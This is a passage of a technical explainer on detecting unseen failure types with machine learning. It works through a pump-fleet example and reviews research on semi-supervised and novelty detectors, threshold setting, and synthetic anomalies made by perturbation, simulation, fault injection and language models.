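| CIFAR-10 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.779 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary classifier did much worse than a detector trained without anomalies. The classifier is trained only to separate normal images from the known anomaly class, not to give high scores to anything else. Deep SAD is also trained to keep normal images close together, so an unfamiliar image is more likely to land far from them.

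The test covered all nine anomaly classes, including the known one, so part of Deep SAD's gain could come from the known class. When the classes are equally large, the overall ROC-AUC is the average of the nine per-class values. Deep SAD's overall ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.779, so even if it ranked the known class perfectly, the other eight would average 0.75. The normal-only detector averaged 0.609, so Deep SAD must have improved on the hidden classes too. On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives 0.893 for the hidden classes, against 0.892 for the normal-only detector, so it is unclear whether detection of the hidden classes improved.

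In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of labelled anomalies the same but drew them from more classes. They also mixed unlabelled anomalies into the training data, which lowered all the scores.

| Known classes | Deep SAD, Fashion-MNIST | Deep SAD, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classifier, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.586 | n/a |
| 1 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.623 |
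| 3 | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.804 | 0.753 |

A greater variety of known classes clearly raised the overall score, but this time the calculation can't show that it helped with hidden types. With five known classes on CIFAR-10, the overall score was 0.804, which a detector could reach by ranking those five perfectly and scoring only 0.56 on the other four.

The AnoOnly experiment scored hidden classes separately, and the results mostly favour training on more known classes. Going from one known class to five raised the hidden-class score from 0.717 to 0.799 for AnoOnly and from 0.721 to 0.776 for over-sampled Deep SAD, but lowered it from 0.688 to 0.635 for plain Deep SAD. The hidden classes differed each time, so some of the change could come from which classes remained hidden.

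For the pumps, this is a reason to spend money on a few records of a failure unlike type A rather than on many more records of type A. An engineer could get records of a different failure from another site or by deliberately damaging a test pump.

### Hidden-type tests in 2025 and 2026

The detectors in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and papers on newer ones often report higher scores. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, September 2026) shows that some of this apparent progress depends on the scoring method. The study examined detectors for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as accounts and the payments between them. The researchers reran two recent detectors, DEMO and NSReg, and compared them with their own detector, OUTPOST. They had publicly committed to 40 predictions beforehand, 12 of which were wrong.

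Hossain and colleagues trained each detector on 50 anomalies from one class, then tested it on that class and on classes it had not seen. A neural network's performance goes up and down between passes through the training data, and published results usually come from the pass with the best test score. An engineer can't choose that way, because it requires knowing the labels of future failures. They therefore also chose the pass using separate validation data, which contained only the known class.

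| Graph | DEMO, best test pass | NSReg, best test pass | OUTPOST, best test pass | DEMO, validation choice | NSReg, validation choice | OUTPOST, validation choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.870 | 0.774 | 0.793 | 0.791 |
| Computers | 0.778 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.727 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| CS | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 0.901 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.618 | 0.653 | 0.623 | 0.604 | 0.630 | 0.606 |

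Recent detectors still perform poorly on some hidden-type tests. DEMO led on Photo under the usual rule but came last under the realistic one. Its ROC-AUC fell by 0.114, far more than the gap between any two detectors on that graph. On ogbn-arxiv, the best score under the realistic rule was 0.630. On ogbn-mag, the largest graph, only OUTPOST could run, and it scored 0.573.

The study also found that pseudo-labelling helped on relabelled data but not on real anomalies. In this technique, which OUTPOST uses, a detector labels some of the unlabelled records itself and trains on them. Pseudo-labelling raised ROC-AUC by 0.038 to 0.065 on the three small graphs with relabelled classes, but gave no benefit on any of three graphs with real fraud. Those three graphs do not divide fraud into types, however, so results on them can't show how well the detectors would find a new kind.

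The pump engineer would face the same problem when choosing settings, because validation data with only known types would lead the engineer to pick the settings that work best for those types. One remedy is to hide two types, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. But only types A and B have enough records for a useful test, and hiding both would leave just seven failures for training.

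*Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) extends tests on hidden defect types to three-dimensional industrial data and varies the number of known examples. Its test set contains only normal samples and defect types left out of training, so good results on known types cannot raise the score.

Pump records are usually time series, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *IMPACT* that artificial anomalies designed for images work badly on such data. Flipping part of a heart trace, for example, produces a signal that no heart could make. Their method estimates how each training record affects the detector's errors on validation data. If a record labelled normal appears to increase those errors, the method relabels it as an anomaly. It also alters normal records near the border to create artificial anomalies. They report better results than earlier methods on several real data sets.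 Relabelling could help with the pumps if some early failures went unnoticed and were logged as normal operation, but the method might also relabel a rare start-up as an anomaly.

*The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025), a survey, reports that methods based on large pretrained models, some of which need no further training, are gradually replacing training on a few known anomalies. These models add knowledge from outside the records, which is necessary for detecting an unseen type. They also make hidden-type tests harder to trust, because the huge collection of images and text used to train them may already include the type the researchers meant to hide.

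## Detecting departures from normal behaviour

A novelty detector trains only on normal records, so it can flag a type F failure without an example of one, but its success depends on what it measures. In the radio experiment described earlier, such a detector found nearly all the wideband attacks but almost none of the narrowband ones.

The calculations below give each pump reading in standard deviations from that sensor's normal average. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that the ten sensors' readings vary independently in normal operation and follow bell curves. As before, type F changes only sensor 10's reading, by six standard deviations, up in the northern fleet and down in the southern one.

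### Enclosing the normal records

A simple novelty detector squares the ten readings, adds the squares and flags the record if the total is too large, which means it flags any record outside a sphere centred on the normal average. Normal records have an average total of 10, and 1% of them exceed 23.2. Type F records average 46, because the shift adds 36, and about 98% of them exceed 23.2. The direction of the shift doesn't affect the total, so the detector works in both fleets.

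Support vector data description (SVDD) fits the sphere to the data. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, explain that training minimises

radius² + (sum of excesses) / (ν × n)

Here n is the number of training records, and a record's excess is the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds radius², or zero if it lies inside the sphere. The engineer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1. Raising radius² by a small amount adds that amount to the first term but lowers the excess of every record outside. This reduces the total as long as more than ν × n records are outside, so the sphere grows until at most ν × n remain there. With ν at 0.01, that is at most 999 of the 99,900 normal pump records.

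Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) proposed the one-class support vector machine in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. The method replaces distances from a centre with similarities to training records. With the usual similarity function, the Gaussian kernel, it is equivalent to SVDD, and its boundary can follow the shape of the normal data instead of being round. For ten sensors, a common setting makes the similarity e^(−d²/10), where d is the distance between two records. Two normal pump records have a d² of about 20 and a similarity of about 0.14. A type F record and a normal one have a d² of about 56 and a similarity of about 0.004, so type F stands out clearly. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since comparing every pair of normal pump records means calculating about five billion similarities.

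Deep SVDD, the neural-network detector from the previous section, avoids that cost. It pulls normal records towards a fixed centre, but Ruff and colleagues show that if the network has bias terms (constants added inside its layers), it can send every record to the centre whatever the readings are. This minimises the loss but detects nothing, so they leave out the bias terms and fix the centre before training.

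A milder version of the same problem could affect type F. If sensor 10 varies at random in normal operation, any influence it has on the network's output moves normal records away from the centre, so training tends to remove that influence. Deep SVDD could then miss type F even though the plain sphere finds it.

### Isolating a record with random splits

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It consists of many random trees, and the algorithm builds each one as follows:

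1. Draw a random sample of normal records, often 256.
2. Choose a sensor at random, and a random split point between its lowest and highest readings in the sample.
3. Divide the sample at that point, and repeat step 2 in each part until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

A new record then passes down each tree. Unusual records tend to reach the end after fewer splits, so a short average path gives a high anomaly score.

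In a sample of 256, sensor 10 typically ranges from about −2.8 to 2.8. If the first split uses sensor 10, a normal record stays with 80% of the sample on average, but a type F record, which is always at one extreme, stays with only 50%. Type F records are therefore isolated sooner in both fleets.

The signal is weaker than the sphere's because each split has only a one-in-ten chance of using sensor 10. A path of eight splits, the usual depth limit for samples of 256, has a 43% chance of never using it. The forest also can't distinguish a reading of 6 from a reading of 60, because both lie beyond every split point.

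### Reconstructing a record

An autoencoder compresses each record to a few numbers and rebuilds the readings from them. If trained on normal data, it can learn how the sensors usually relate to each other. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum of squared differences between the actual and rebuilt readings.

Suppose load, speed and inlet pressure together determine all ten readings, apart from noise, and the autoencoder compresses each record to three numbers. In a type F failure, nine sensors are consistent with ordinary operation and sensor 10 is not. No setting of the three numbers fits all ten readings, so the reconstruction error is large. It will usually be largest on sensor 10, so the crew can see where to look. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used reconstruction this way to locate the parts of scans that had caused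 a liver-segmentation model to fail. On abdominal CT scans, mean squared error was not the best way to score the reconstructions.

If sensor 10 varies independently of the rest, whether the network detects type F depends on how much it compresses each record. A network that uses one of its three numbers for sensor 10 may copy the reading, however extreme, and miss type F. Ruff and colleagues describe the degree of compression as the main difficulty with autoencoders. A network can copy every record if there is no compression, but reconstructs everything as the average if there is too much.

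Larger models also use reconstruction error, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives diffusion models as an example. Other detectors flag records they estimate to be improbable, but this can fail. Zhang and colleagues describe models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles that gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of image they had trained on, so flagging improbable images did worse than guessing.

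Some researchers explained this by arguing that images of house numbers have high probability density under the true distribution but occupy such a small region that they are never drawn. Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the models estimate the distribution wrongly, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animal and vehicle images, however many they drew.

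### Setting the threshold from normal records

The engineer needs only normal records to set the threshold, but the detector should not have trained on them, because a flexible model usually scores its own training records too low. The engineer could train on 79,900 of the normal pump records and score the other 20,000. To get a false positive rate of 1%, the engineer would set the threshold at the 200th highest score.

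Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out normal records works for any novelty detector and any distribution of scores, as long as future normal records come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. With 20,000 held-out records and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate will be between about 0.87% and 1.14% in 95% of cases. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes at the 20th highest score and the range is proportionally wider, from about 0.06% to 0.15%. Consecutive readings from one pump are nearly identical, so the engineer should hold out whole pumps or whole weeks, or the true rate could be further from the target than these ranges suggest.

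Recall on an unseen failure type cannot be calculated this way, because it depends on how that type's records would score. The table compares the sphere with a detector that flags a record if any one sensor's reading is more than 3.29 standard deviations from its average. Both have a false positive rate of 1%.

| Unseen failure | Recall, sphere | Recall, largest single deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 10 shifts by 2 | 8% | 11% |
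| Sensor 10 shifts by 3 | 26% | 39% |
| Sensor 10 shifts by 4 | 58% | 76% |
| Sensor 10 shifts by 6 | 98% | over 99% |
| All ten sensors shift by 1.5 | 81% | 31% |

The normal records are the same in every row, so the engineer can't use them to predict which row will apply or to choose the better detector. The better detector depends on whether the next failure affects one sensor strongly or all of them slightly.

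Irrelevant sensors make detection harder. If the engineer adds 990 sensors that type F does not affect, and resets the sphere's threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1%, recall on the six-standard-deviation shift falls from 98% to between 6% and 7%. Benchmark results on simple data can therefore be misleading. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of its time performed close to random guessing on realistic, high-dimensional images.

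### Where normality and health come apart

A novelty detector measures how unusual a record is, not whether the pump is failing. If a cracked bearing has not yet changed any reading, the detector cannot distinguish it from a healthy one. Zhang and colleagues prove that when failures and normal operation can produce the same readings, every detector makes some errors, even with perfect knowledge of normal data. Collecting more normal records does not help here, but adding a vibration sensor might.

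Harmless events can also look unusual. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning for Video Anomaly Detection* that a video surveillance detector trained only on normal footage may flag anything it has not seen before, which raises the false positive rate. For the pumps, such a detector could flag a new lubricant or the first start-up in freezing weather. Keeping every normal record helps the detector recognise states that have already occurred, as the under-sampling section explained, but not new ones.

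Normal behaviour also drifts. If the average of a single sensor moves by one standard deviation as the pumps age, the sphere's false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%. If a hot summer moves all ten sensor averages by that much, the rate reaches 31%. Retraining on recent records lowers the rate again, but it can also cause the detector to classify a slowly failing pump as normal.

Some failures show only in the relation between sensors. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.95, and a leak makes one read 2 and the other −2. Neither reading is extreme, and the sphere's total is about 16 on average, well below the threshold of 23.2. But the normal difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so a difference of 4 is more than 12 standard deviations from the mean. An autoencoder that has learned the relation would probably catch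 this leak, as would a distance measure that allows for correlations.

Other failures show only over time. If sensor 10 freezes at its average value, each record looks slightly more normal than usual. The sphere flags only about 0.6% of these records, a smaller share than it flags from healthy pumps. To catch a frozen sensor, the engineer can add features that describe recent history, such as how much each reading has varied over the past hour.

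### Which detectors suit which anomalies

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, compared 30 anomaly detectors on 57 data sets. None of the 14 detectors that use no labels was significantly better overall than the others. Deep SVDD and other neural methods did worse than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training and tuning a network without labels.

Clear differences appeared when researchers generated one kind of anomaly at a time. They fitted a model to the normal records in each data set, then altered the model to produce anomalies.

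| Anomaly | How the researchers generated it | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Spread each normal cluster more widely | Local outlier factor |
| Global | Drew each feature evenly from slightly more than its full range | k nearest neighbours |
| Dependency | Kept each feature's distribution but removed the relations between features | k nearest neighbours |
| Clustered | Moved the average of the normal data far away | One-class support vector machine |

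The k-nearest-neighbours detector scores a record by its distance to the k-th nearest training record. The local outlier factor compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours, so it can find a record that is only slightly outside a dense group.

In ADBench, the local outlier factor did poorly on clustered anomalies. The unlabelled training data also contain anomalies, so a clustered anomaly can have other anomalies as its neighbours and look normal. A pump engineer can largely avoid this problem by removing all recorded failures before training.

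Over-sampling anomalies makes detectors that don't use labels perform worse. When Han and colleagues repeated each anomaly up to six times, the median ROC-AUC of these detectors fell by about 16%, while detectors that used labels were almost unaffected. An engineer who duplicates failures for a classifier should therefore keep the copies out of the novelty detector's training data.

Labels generally helped. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most detectors designed to combine a few labels with unlabelled data beat the best detector that used no labels. But the random split put the same mixture of anomalies in the training and test data, so this is weak evidence of how well they detect types of anomaly not seen in training.

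Most detectors that used labels did worse on local, global and dependency anomalies than the best detector that used none. Han and colleagues suggest that a few labelled anomalies cannot represent all the forms such anomalies take, and may bias the detector towards the labelled forms. On clustered anomalies, which resemble one another, a few labels were enough to beat the one-class support vector machine. An engineer who knows what kind of departure to expect may therefore gain more from choosing a suitable detector than from labelling more failures.

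### What theory rules out

As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues proved that every single-score detector, including the sphere, cannot detect some kinds of anomaly. For example, the sphere could not detect a failure that would leave the distribution of the squared total unchanged but concentrate the whole total in sensor 10, with the other nine sensors exactly at their averages. It flags 1% of these failures, the same as for healthy pumps. The detector based on the largest single deviation flags about 37% of them, but it cannot detect some other anomalies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors is useful only after specifying which anomalies matter.

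Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that no one should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They prove that if novel and normal records never overlap but can otherwise lie anywhere, detectors built from standard neural networks can learn to separate them only if the number of possible records is finite. Ten digital sensors with 1,000 levels each meet this condition, but they have 10³⁰ possible combinations of readings, too many for the result to help in practice.

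For the easier case mentioned earlier, in which a known minimum distance separates novel records from the normal region, Garov and Chaudhuri accept a record as normal only if it lies within that distance of a recorded normal one. This cautious rule misses no failures if the assumption holds, but it raises false alarms until the records cover the whole normal region.

Covering the region could take a very long time. Suppose the known distance is one standard deviation and every sensor's readings stay within three standard deviations of its average. Dividing this space into cubes in which any two points are at most one standard deviation apart takes about six trillion cubes. Readings from real pumps fall in far fewer of these cubes if the sensors' readings are correlated, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties of real data may explain why detectors often work better than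 the theory predicts.

### A guarantee that needs unlabelled failures

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to guarantee a chosen recall without labelled examples of the novel cases. The method needs a clean set of known cases, an unlabelled set that also contains novel cases, and the share of novel cases in that set, α.

For any threshold, let C be the share of clean records that score below it and M the share of unlabelled records that do. Since the unlabelled set is a mixture, the share of novel cases below the threshold must be

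(M − (1 − α) × C) / α

Suppose 10% of the unlabelled records are novel, and 98% of clean records and 90% of unlabelled ones score below some threshold. The share of novel cases below it is then (0.90 − 0.9 × 0.98) / 0.1, or 18%, so recall is 82%. The algorithm picks the highest threshold that gives the recall the engineer wants. Given enough data, the recall guarantee holds even if the anomaly detector is poor, but a poor detector raises many false alarms.

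Because the method divides by α, it needs very large samples when novel cases are rare. At the pumps' base rate of 0.1%, an error of 0.01 percentage points in M changes the estimated recall by 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' formula requires about 315,000 records in each set to keep the error in recall within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence if α is 10%, but about 3.5 billion if α is 0.1%. They found the formula's bound fairly loose, so less data may be enough in practice.

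One test of the method used an isolation forest on simulated records with nine features, where each novel case had three or four features shifted by three standard deviations. With 100 records in each set and 1% novel cases, the average recall was 71%, against a target of 98%. With 10,000 records and 10% novel cases, it was 97.5%, at a false positive rate of about 9%. A perfectly placed threshold would have had a false positive rate of about 4%.

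The guarantee also holds with an upper limit on α, provided that novel cases tend to score higher than normal ones, but a loose limit can greatly increase false positives. On six real data sets, overestimating α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points raised recall by 1 to 5 percentage points and the false positive rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

The guarantee also assumes that future novel cases come from the same distribution as those already in the unlabelled set. The guarantee could help an engineer whose logs contain type F failures that nobody has recognised. It does not cover type F if that failure has never occurred in any of the pumps, because the unlabelled records then contain no examples of it.

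## Synthetic failures built on outside knowledge

To train a detector on a failure that has never occurred, an engineer has to get examples from a source other than the failure records, such as an assumption about how failures differ from normal operation, data from elsewhere, a physical model or written knowledge. Any of these can be wrong, and a detector trained on the resulting examples will be wrong in the same way.

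### Scattering points around normal data

The simplest artificial anomalies require no knowledge of particular failures. The engineer scatters random points over the range of possible readings, labels them abnormal and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the normal records. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel prove in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005) that, with enough data and a suitable classifier, this method finds the regions where normal data are sparse.

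The random points come from a reference distribution, which the engineer chooses. Let h(x) be the density of normal records at x divided by the density of the reference distribution there, and let ρ be the number of reference points for each normal record in the training data. Among the training examples at x, the share that are normal is

h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

This share exceeds one half exactly when h(x) is greater than ρ. A classifier that learns the shares correctly therefore flags every region where h(x) is below ρ. The engineer can move this boundary by changing the number of reference points.

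Take sensor 10 alone, with normal readings on a bell curve and reference points spread evenly from −10 to 10 standard deviations:

| Reference points per normal record | Readings flagged | Share of normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | beyond ±2.0 | 4% |
| 0.1 | beyond ±3.0 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | beyond ±3.7 | 0.03% |

All three detectors would flag at least 99% of type F records in both fleets.

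Outside knowledge guides the choice of reference distribution. An engineer who expects sensor 10 to fall might scatter reference points only between −10 and 0. The training data would have no abnormal examples above zero, so the classifier would not learn to flag a reading of 6 and would miss type F in the north. Steinwart and colleagues call the error from a wrongly guessed reference distribution "model error". They warn that a detector can separate normal data from the reference points almost perfectly and still do badly on the cases that matter.

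Scattering reference points evenly also works poorly with many sensors. If the points cover −10 to 10 on all ten sensors, only about two in 100,000 (0.3⁹) would have the other nine readings within ±3, as type F usually does. The rest would have several very abnormal readings at once, which even a crude detector would catch.

### Changing one feature of a real record

In *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2001) create artificial anomalies close to the normal data by copying a normal record and changing one feature. They create more anomalies for features with rare values, so that the learner draws a tight boundary around small groups of normal records instead of merging them with large ones. They assume that the training data represent normal behaviour well, so a record that is close to the training data but absent from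 it is probably abnormal.

They trained a rule learner on normal network connections and an equal number of artificial anomalies, then tested it on 22 types of intrusion, none of which was in the training data. It flagged 94.26% of the intrusions, but recall varied greatly:

| Kind of intrusion | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overloading a service | 94.3% |
| Gaining remote access to an account | 66.7% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 47.1% |
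| Probing the network for weaknesses | 1.3% |

The overall figure is high because attacks that overload a service dominate the test data. Recall averaged only about 49% across the 22 types. The detector found at least half of the connections for 13 types and none for five. Probing may have been hard to detect because it consists of many connections, each of which can look ordinary on its own.

The reported "false alarm rate" of 2.02% is one minus the precision, not the false positive rate, so it would be much higher on a network where intrusions were rarer than in the test data.

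Fan and colleagues then added known intrusions to the training data, a few types at a time, and checked recall on the types still left out. In 92 of these 122 checks, the detector found at least half of the intrusions of the unseen type. The share of false alarms fell below 0.4%.

The traffic came from a simulated military network, which may have made detection easier. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, compared the following year's data from the same evaluation programme with real traffic. They found signs of simulation artefacts that a detector could use to catch new attacks.

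For the pumps, changing one reading at a time suits type F, which affects a single sensor. But if the engineer draws the new values only from recorded ones, no artificial anomaly will have a reading on sensor 10 as extreme as type F's. The method would instead produce unusual combinations of readings, such as the disagreement between two normally matching sensors caused by the leak in the previous section. To cover type F, the engineer has to decide how far beyond the recorded range the new values should go.

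### Cutting and pasting normal images

Some artificial anomalies help a detector even though they look little like real failures. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, make theirs from photographs of undamaged products:

1. Cut a small rectangle out of the photograph.
2. Optionally rotate it or change its colours.
3. Paste it somewhere else in the same photograph.

A neural network learns to distinguish the altered photographs from the originals. The detector then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network's internal descriptions of normal images and flags any image whose description is far from the centre.

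The researchers tested this on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, with real defects only in the test set. They compared it with a network that had learned to recognise how far an image had been turned. The table gives ROC-AUC:

| What the network learned to recognise | Average | Carpet | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the image | 0.731 | 0.297 | 0.605 |
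| Pasted rectangles | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.999 |
| Pasted thin strips | 0.935 | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| Rectangles and strips | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.999 |

When the researchers plotted the network's descriptions of the images, the pasted images hardly overlapped with the real defects, but both were separate from the normal images. The network had apparently learned to detect breaks in a regular surface, which include real cracks and holes.

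This knowledge is useful only when anomalies are local irregularities. On CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are other kinds of object, the order reversed, with CutPaste scoring 0.694 and rotation 0.913. A photograph of a dog among photographs of trucks has no damaged patch to detect. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, moved patches similarly suited carpet but not images of the digestive tract.

An engineer could replace an hour of one pump sensor's readings with an hour from another day. A network trained on such records might learn to detect when sensors disagree with each other, but the records would contain no readings outside the range already recorded.

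### Training on unrelated data

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use real data from outside the task instead of altering normal data. They start with a network that sorts images into known classes, then continue its training with outside images mixed in. The network still learns to predict the right class for images from the known classes, but it also learns to give every class the same probability when an image comes from outside them. After training, the detector treats an image as an anomaly if the network gives no class a high probability.

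For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the outside images came from a huge collection of web images, while the test anomalies came from other sources, such as sets of texture and house-number images. At a recall of 95%, outlier exposure cut the average false positive rate from 34.9% to 9.5%. A rate of 9.5% would still mean about 9,500 false alarms on the normal pump records.

Synthetic outliers helped much less than outside images. Adding noise to the training images did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern. In a separate comparison, the false positive rate was 32.3% for the original network, 37.3% after training with images from a GAN and 11.8% after training with outside images. The GAN images raised the ROC-AUC slightly, from 0.881 to 0.896, but outside images raised it to 0.972.

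Variety in the outside data matters more than resemblance to the anomalies. For example, natural photographs helped a house-number classifier detect emojis. When Hendrycks and colleagues drew outside images from 10 classes of another data set, the average PR-AUC was 0.785. It rose to 0.851 with 30 classes and 0.853 with 50.

Outlier exposure fails when the network can identify the outside data by a superficial difference. In experiments with text, researchers had to make the outside sentences more like the normal ones, because the network could otherwise learn easy cues that did not help it detect new anomalies. Similarly, a pump engineer might use records from fans and compressors as outside data. If those machines log a reading every ten seconds and the pumps log one every minute, the network may learn only to recognise the logging interval.

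### Practising on varied anomalies

Artificial anomalies can also be combined with a few known failures. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use them to make a detector practise on anomalies it has not trained on:

1. Divide the normal images into three clusters.
2. Build a training set from one cluster, half of the known anomalies and artificial anomalies made by one method, such as CutPaste.
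3. Build a practice test from a different cluster, the other known anomalies and artificial anomalies made by another method.
4. Repeat this to get seven pairs of training set and practice test, and train a model on each training set.
5. Update a single combined model using the errors on all the practice tests, with more weight on models that seem to generalise well.

The researchers applied this to DRA, Ding and colleagues' detector. They gave it ten known anomalies from one class and tested it only on anomalies from other classes. Average ROC-AUC rose on all six data sets, by 0.003 to 0.032. The largest gain, from 0.822 to 0.854, was on images of the digestive tract.

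These gains are consistent but small, and the practice tests are only as varied as the known anomalies and the pasting methods used to make them. A good model of normal data can work better. In an easier test, where the ten known anomalies came from all classes, the new method averaged 0.970 on MVTec AD, while PatchCore, a detector trained only on normal images, averaged 0.992. PatchCore also scored higher on solar cells (0.916 to 0.850), but lower on the other six data sets where both had results.

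### Simulating a failure before it happens

A physical model can produce examples of a specific failure that nobody has recorded. Suppose the wiring diagram shows that a corroded connector would lower the supply voltage to sensor 10 in the southern fleet. The engineer could then create type F in four steps:

1. Write equations for how a healthy pump's readings depend on its load and speed, and fit them to normal records.
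2. Add the fault to the model, here as a lower voltage at sensor 10.
3. Run the model with and without the fault under the same conditions, at many loads and levels of corrosion.
4. Add the difference between the two runs to real normal records.

If the simulated reading drops from 0.4 to −5.6, the difference is −6, and adding it to a real reading of 1.1 gives −4.9. Adding the difference to real readings keeps the noise and typical behavior of real pumps in the synthetic failures. If the engineer trained the classifier on real normal records and purely simulated failures, it could learn to tell real data from simulated data, and would then classify every real failure as normal.

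A simulator can produce only the faults its equations can express. A model of water flow and pressure can simulate a thousand different blockages, but it cannot produce type F because its equations don't include wiring.

Even a simulator that includes the right fault may get the fault's effects wrong. In *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on simulated faults in robot arms and tested them on real arms. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, no better than chance. A model trained on data from the same simulator recognised which stage of a task a real arm was in, with about 70% of the accuracy that real training data gave. The simulator reproduced the planned movements much better than the forces that reveal a fault.

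Making the simulated data look more like real data barely improved fault detection. After one adjustment, a classifier could hardly distinguish simulated features from real ones, but the ROC-AUC for faults rose only from 0.501 to 0.519. Matching the overall distribution does not ensure that a simulated fault changes the readings as a real fault would.

The researchers then calibrated the simulator for one fault, in which an arm lifts a box of 1.2 kg instead of 0.6 kg. A detector trained only on the calibrated simulations recognised the real fault from the motor current with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, up from 0.61. But the calibration used real recordings of that fault, which an engineer would not have for type F. The calibrated simulator also failed on a robot from another manufacturer, where the extra load moved the current in the opposite direction.

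Petersen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a simpler generator. They fitted a linear model of how load affects the arm, using only normal recordings, and generated training data from it. Using the error in the arm's movement, a detector trained on this data scored 0.90 on the real fault, close to the 0.94 of a detector trained on real examples. They had to know that the fault was a heavier load, but they did not need a recording of it. They tested only one fault on one robot, and differences in how they recorded the normal and faulty runs may have made the fault easier to detect.

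Simulated failures can also be too easy to detect. The researchers discarded 5,138 of 37,500 simulated fault runs because the fault left no measurable trace. This avoids training on failures that look normal, but the remaining faults may be easier to detect than real ones.

Many other studies of simulated faults report success, but on easier questions. Some concern faults that already have real examples. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review, describes cases in which adding simulated faults to a few real ones gave better diagnoses than either source alone. *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of bearings, also trains on both real and simulated faults. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) covers 20 kinds of fault, but its training and test flights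 were both simulated, so its tests could not reveal errors in the simulator.

### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection avoids a simulator's errors because a real machine produces the readings. For type F, the engineer could lower the supply voltage to sensor 10 on a test pump in each fleet and record the readings. If the two fleets' wiring differs, the recordings would show the sensor's reading rising in the north and falling in the south.

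Petersen and colleagues injected 27 types of fault into two robot arms in about seven weeks, for example by loosening a fixture or adding weight to an axis. Software engineers also inject faults into running services. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) covers 11 types of injected fault, including memory leaks, slow network connections and mistakes in the code.

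Fault injection covers only the faults that people think of and can safely cause. *AnoMod* (2026) notes that most data sets of this kind for online services focus on performance problems, such as overloaded processors and network delays, while real systems have many more types of anomaly. An injected fault may also differ from a natural one. For example, a seal with a hole drilled in it may not leak like a seal that has worn down over five years.

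A detector trained on injected faults may not find other types of fault. On the robot arms, detectors tested on familiar fault types from the same recording session had ROC-AUCs of 0.87 and 0.95 in two sessions. Detectors trained on other sessions and tested on unseen fault types scored only 0.41 to 0.53 in the first session and 0.45 to 0.74 in the second. Some of the drop may come from the change of session, but these results give little reason to expect that training on 27 injected fault types will prepare a detector for a new one.

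### Failures proposed by language models

A language model can suggest failures that the engineer has not thought of. The engineer could give it the pump's manual, wiring diagram and list of sensors, and ask how the pump might fail and how each failure would change the readings. The engineer would then estimate the size of each change, preferably with a physical model, and add the changes to normal records.

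The new information comes from the documents in the request and from the manuals, accident reports and repair discussions in the model's training data. If somebody has written about type F failures in other pumps of the same design, the training data may include a description of the type before it occurs locally. But if the engineers of the northern and southern fleets send the same request without their wiring diagrams, the model has no information from which to predict that sensor 10 will rise in one fleet and fall in the other.

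No published experiment seems to have trained a detector on failures proposed by a language model and then tested it on real failures of types absent from the real training data. The closest is *Onnes* (2026), which combines language-model agents with a physical simulator of the refrigerators that cool quantum computers. A classifier distinguished the simulator's output from real readings perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

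The study therefore trained its anomaly detector only on 281 stretches of real, healthy readings. It then used physics to calculate five classes of fault and added them to other real readings, and the detector caught every fault. This is a sensible way to check a novelty detector when no failures are available. But perfect recall on synthetic faults doesn't show how well the detector would do on real ones. And because the faults were calculated from physics, the result doesn't show whether a language model can propose useful synthetic faults.

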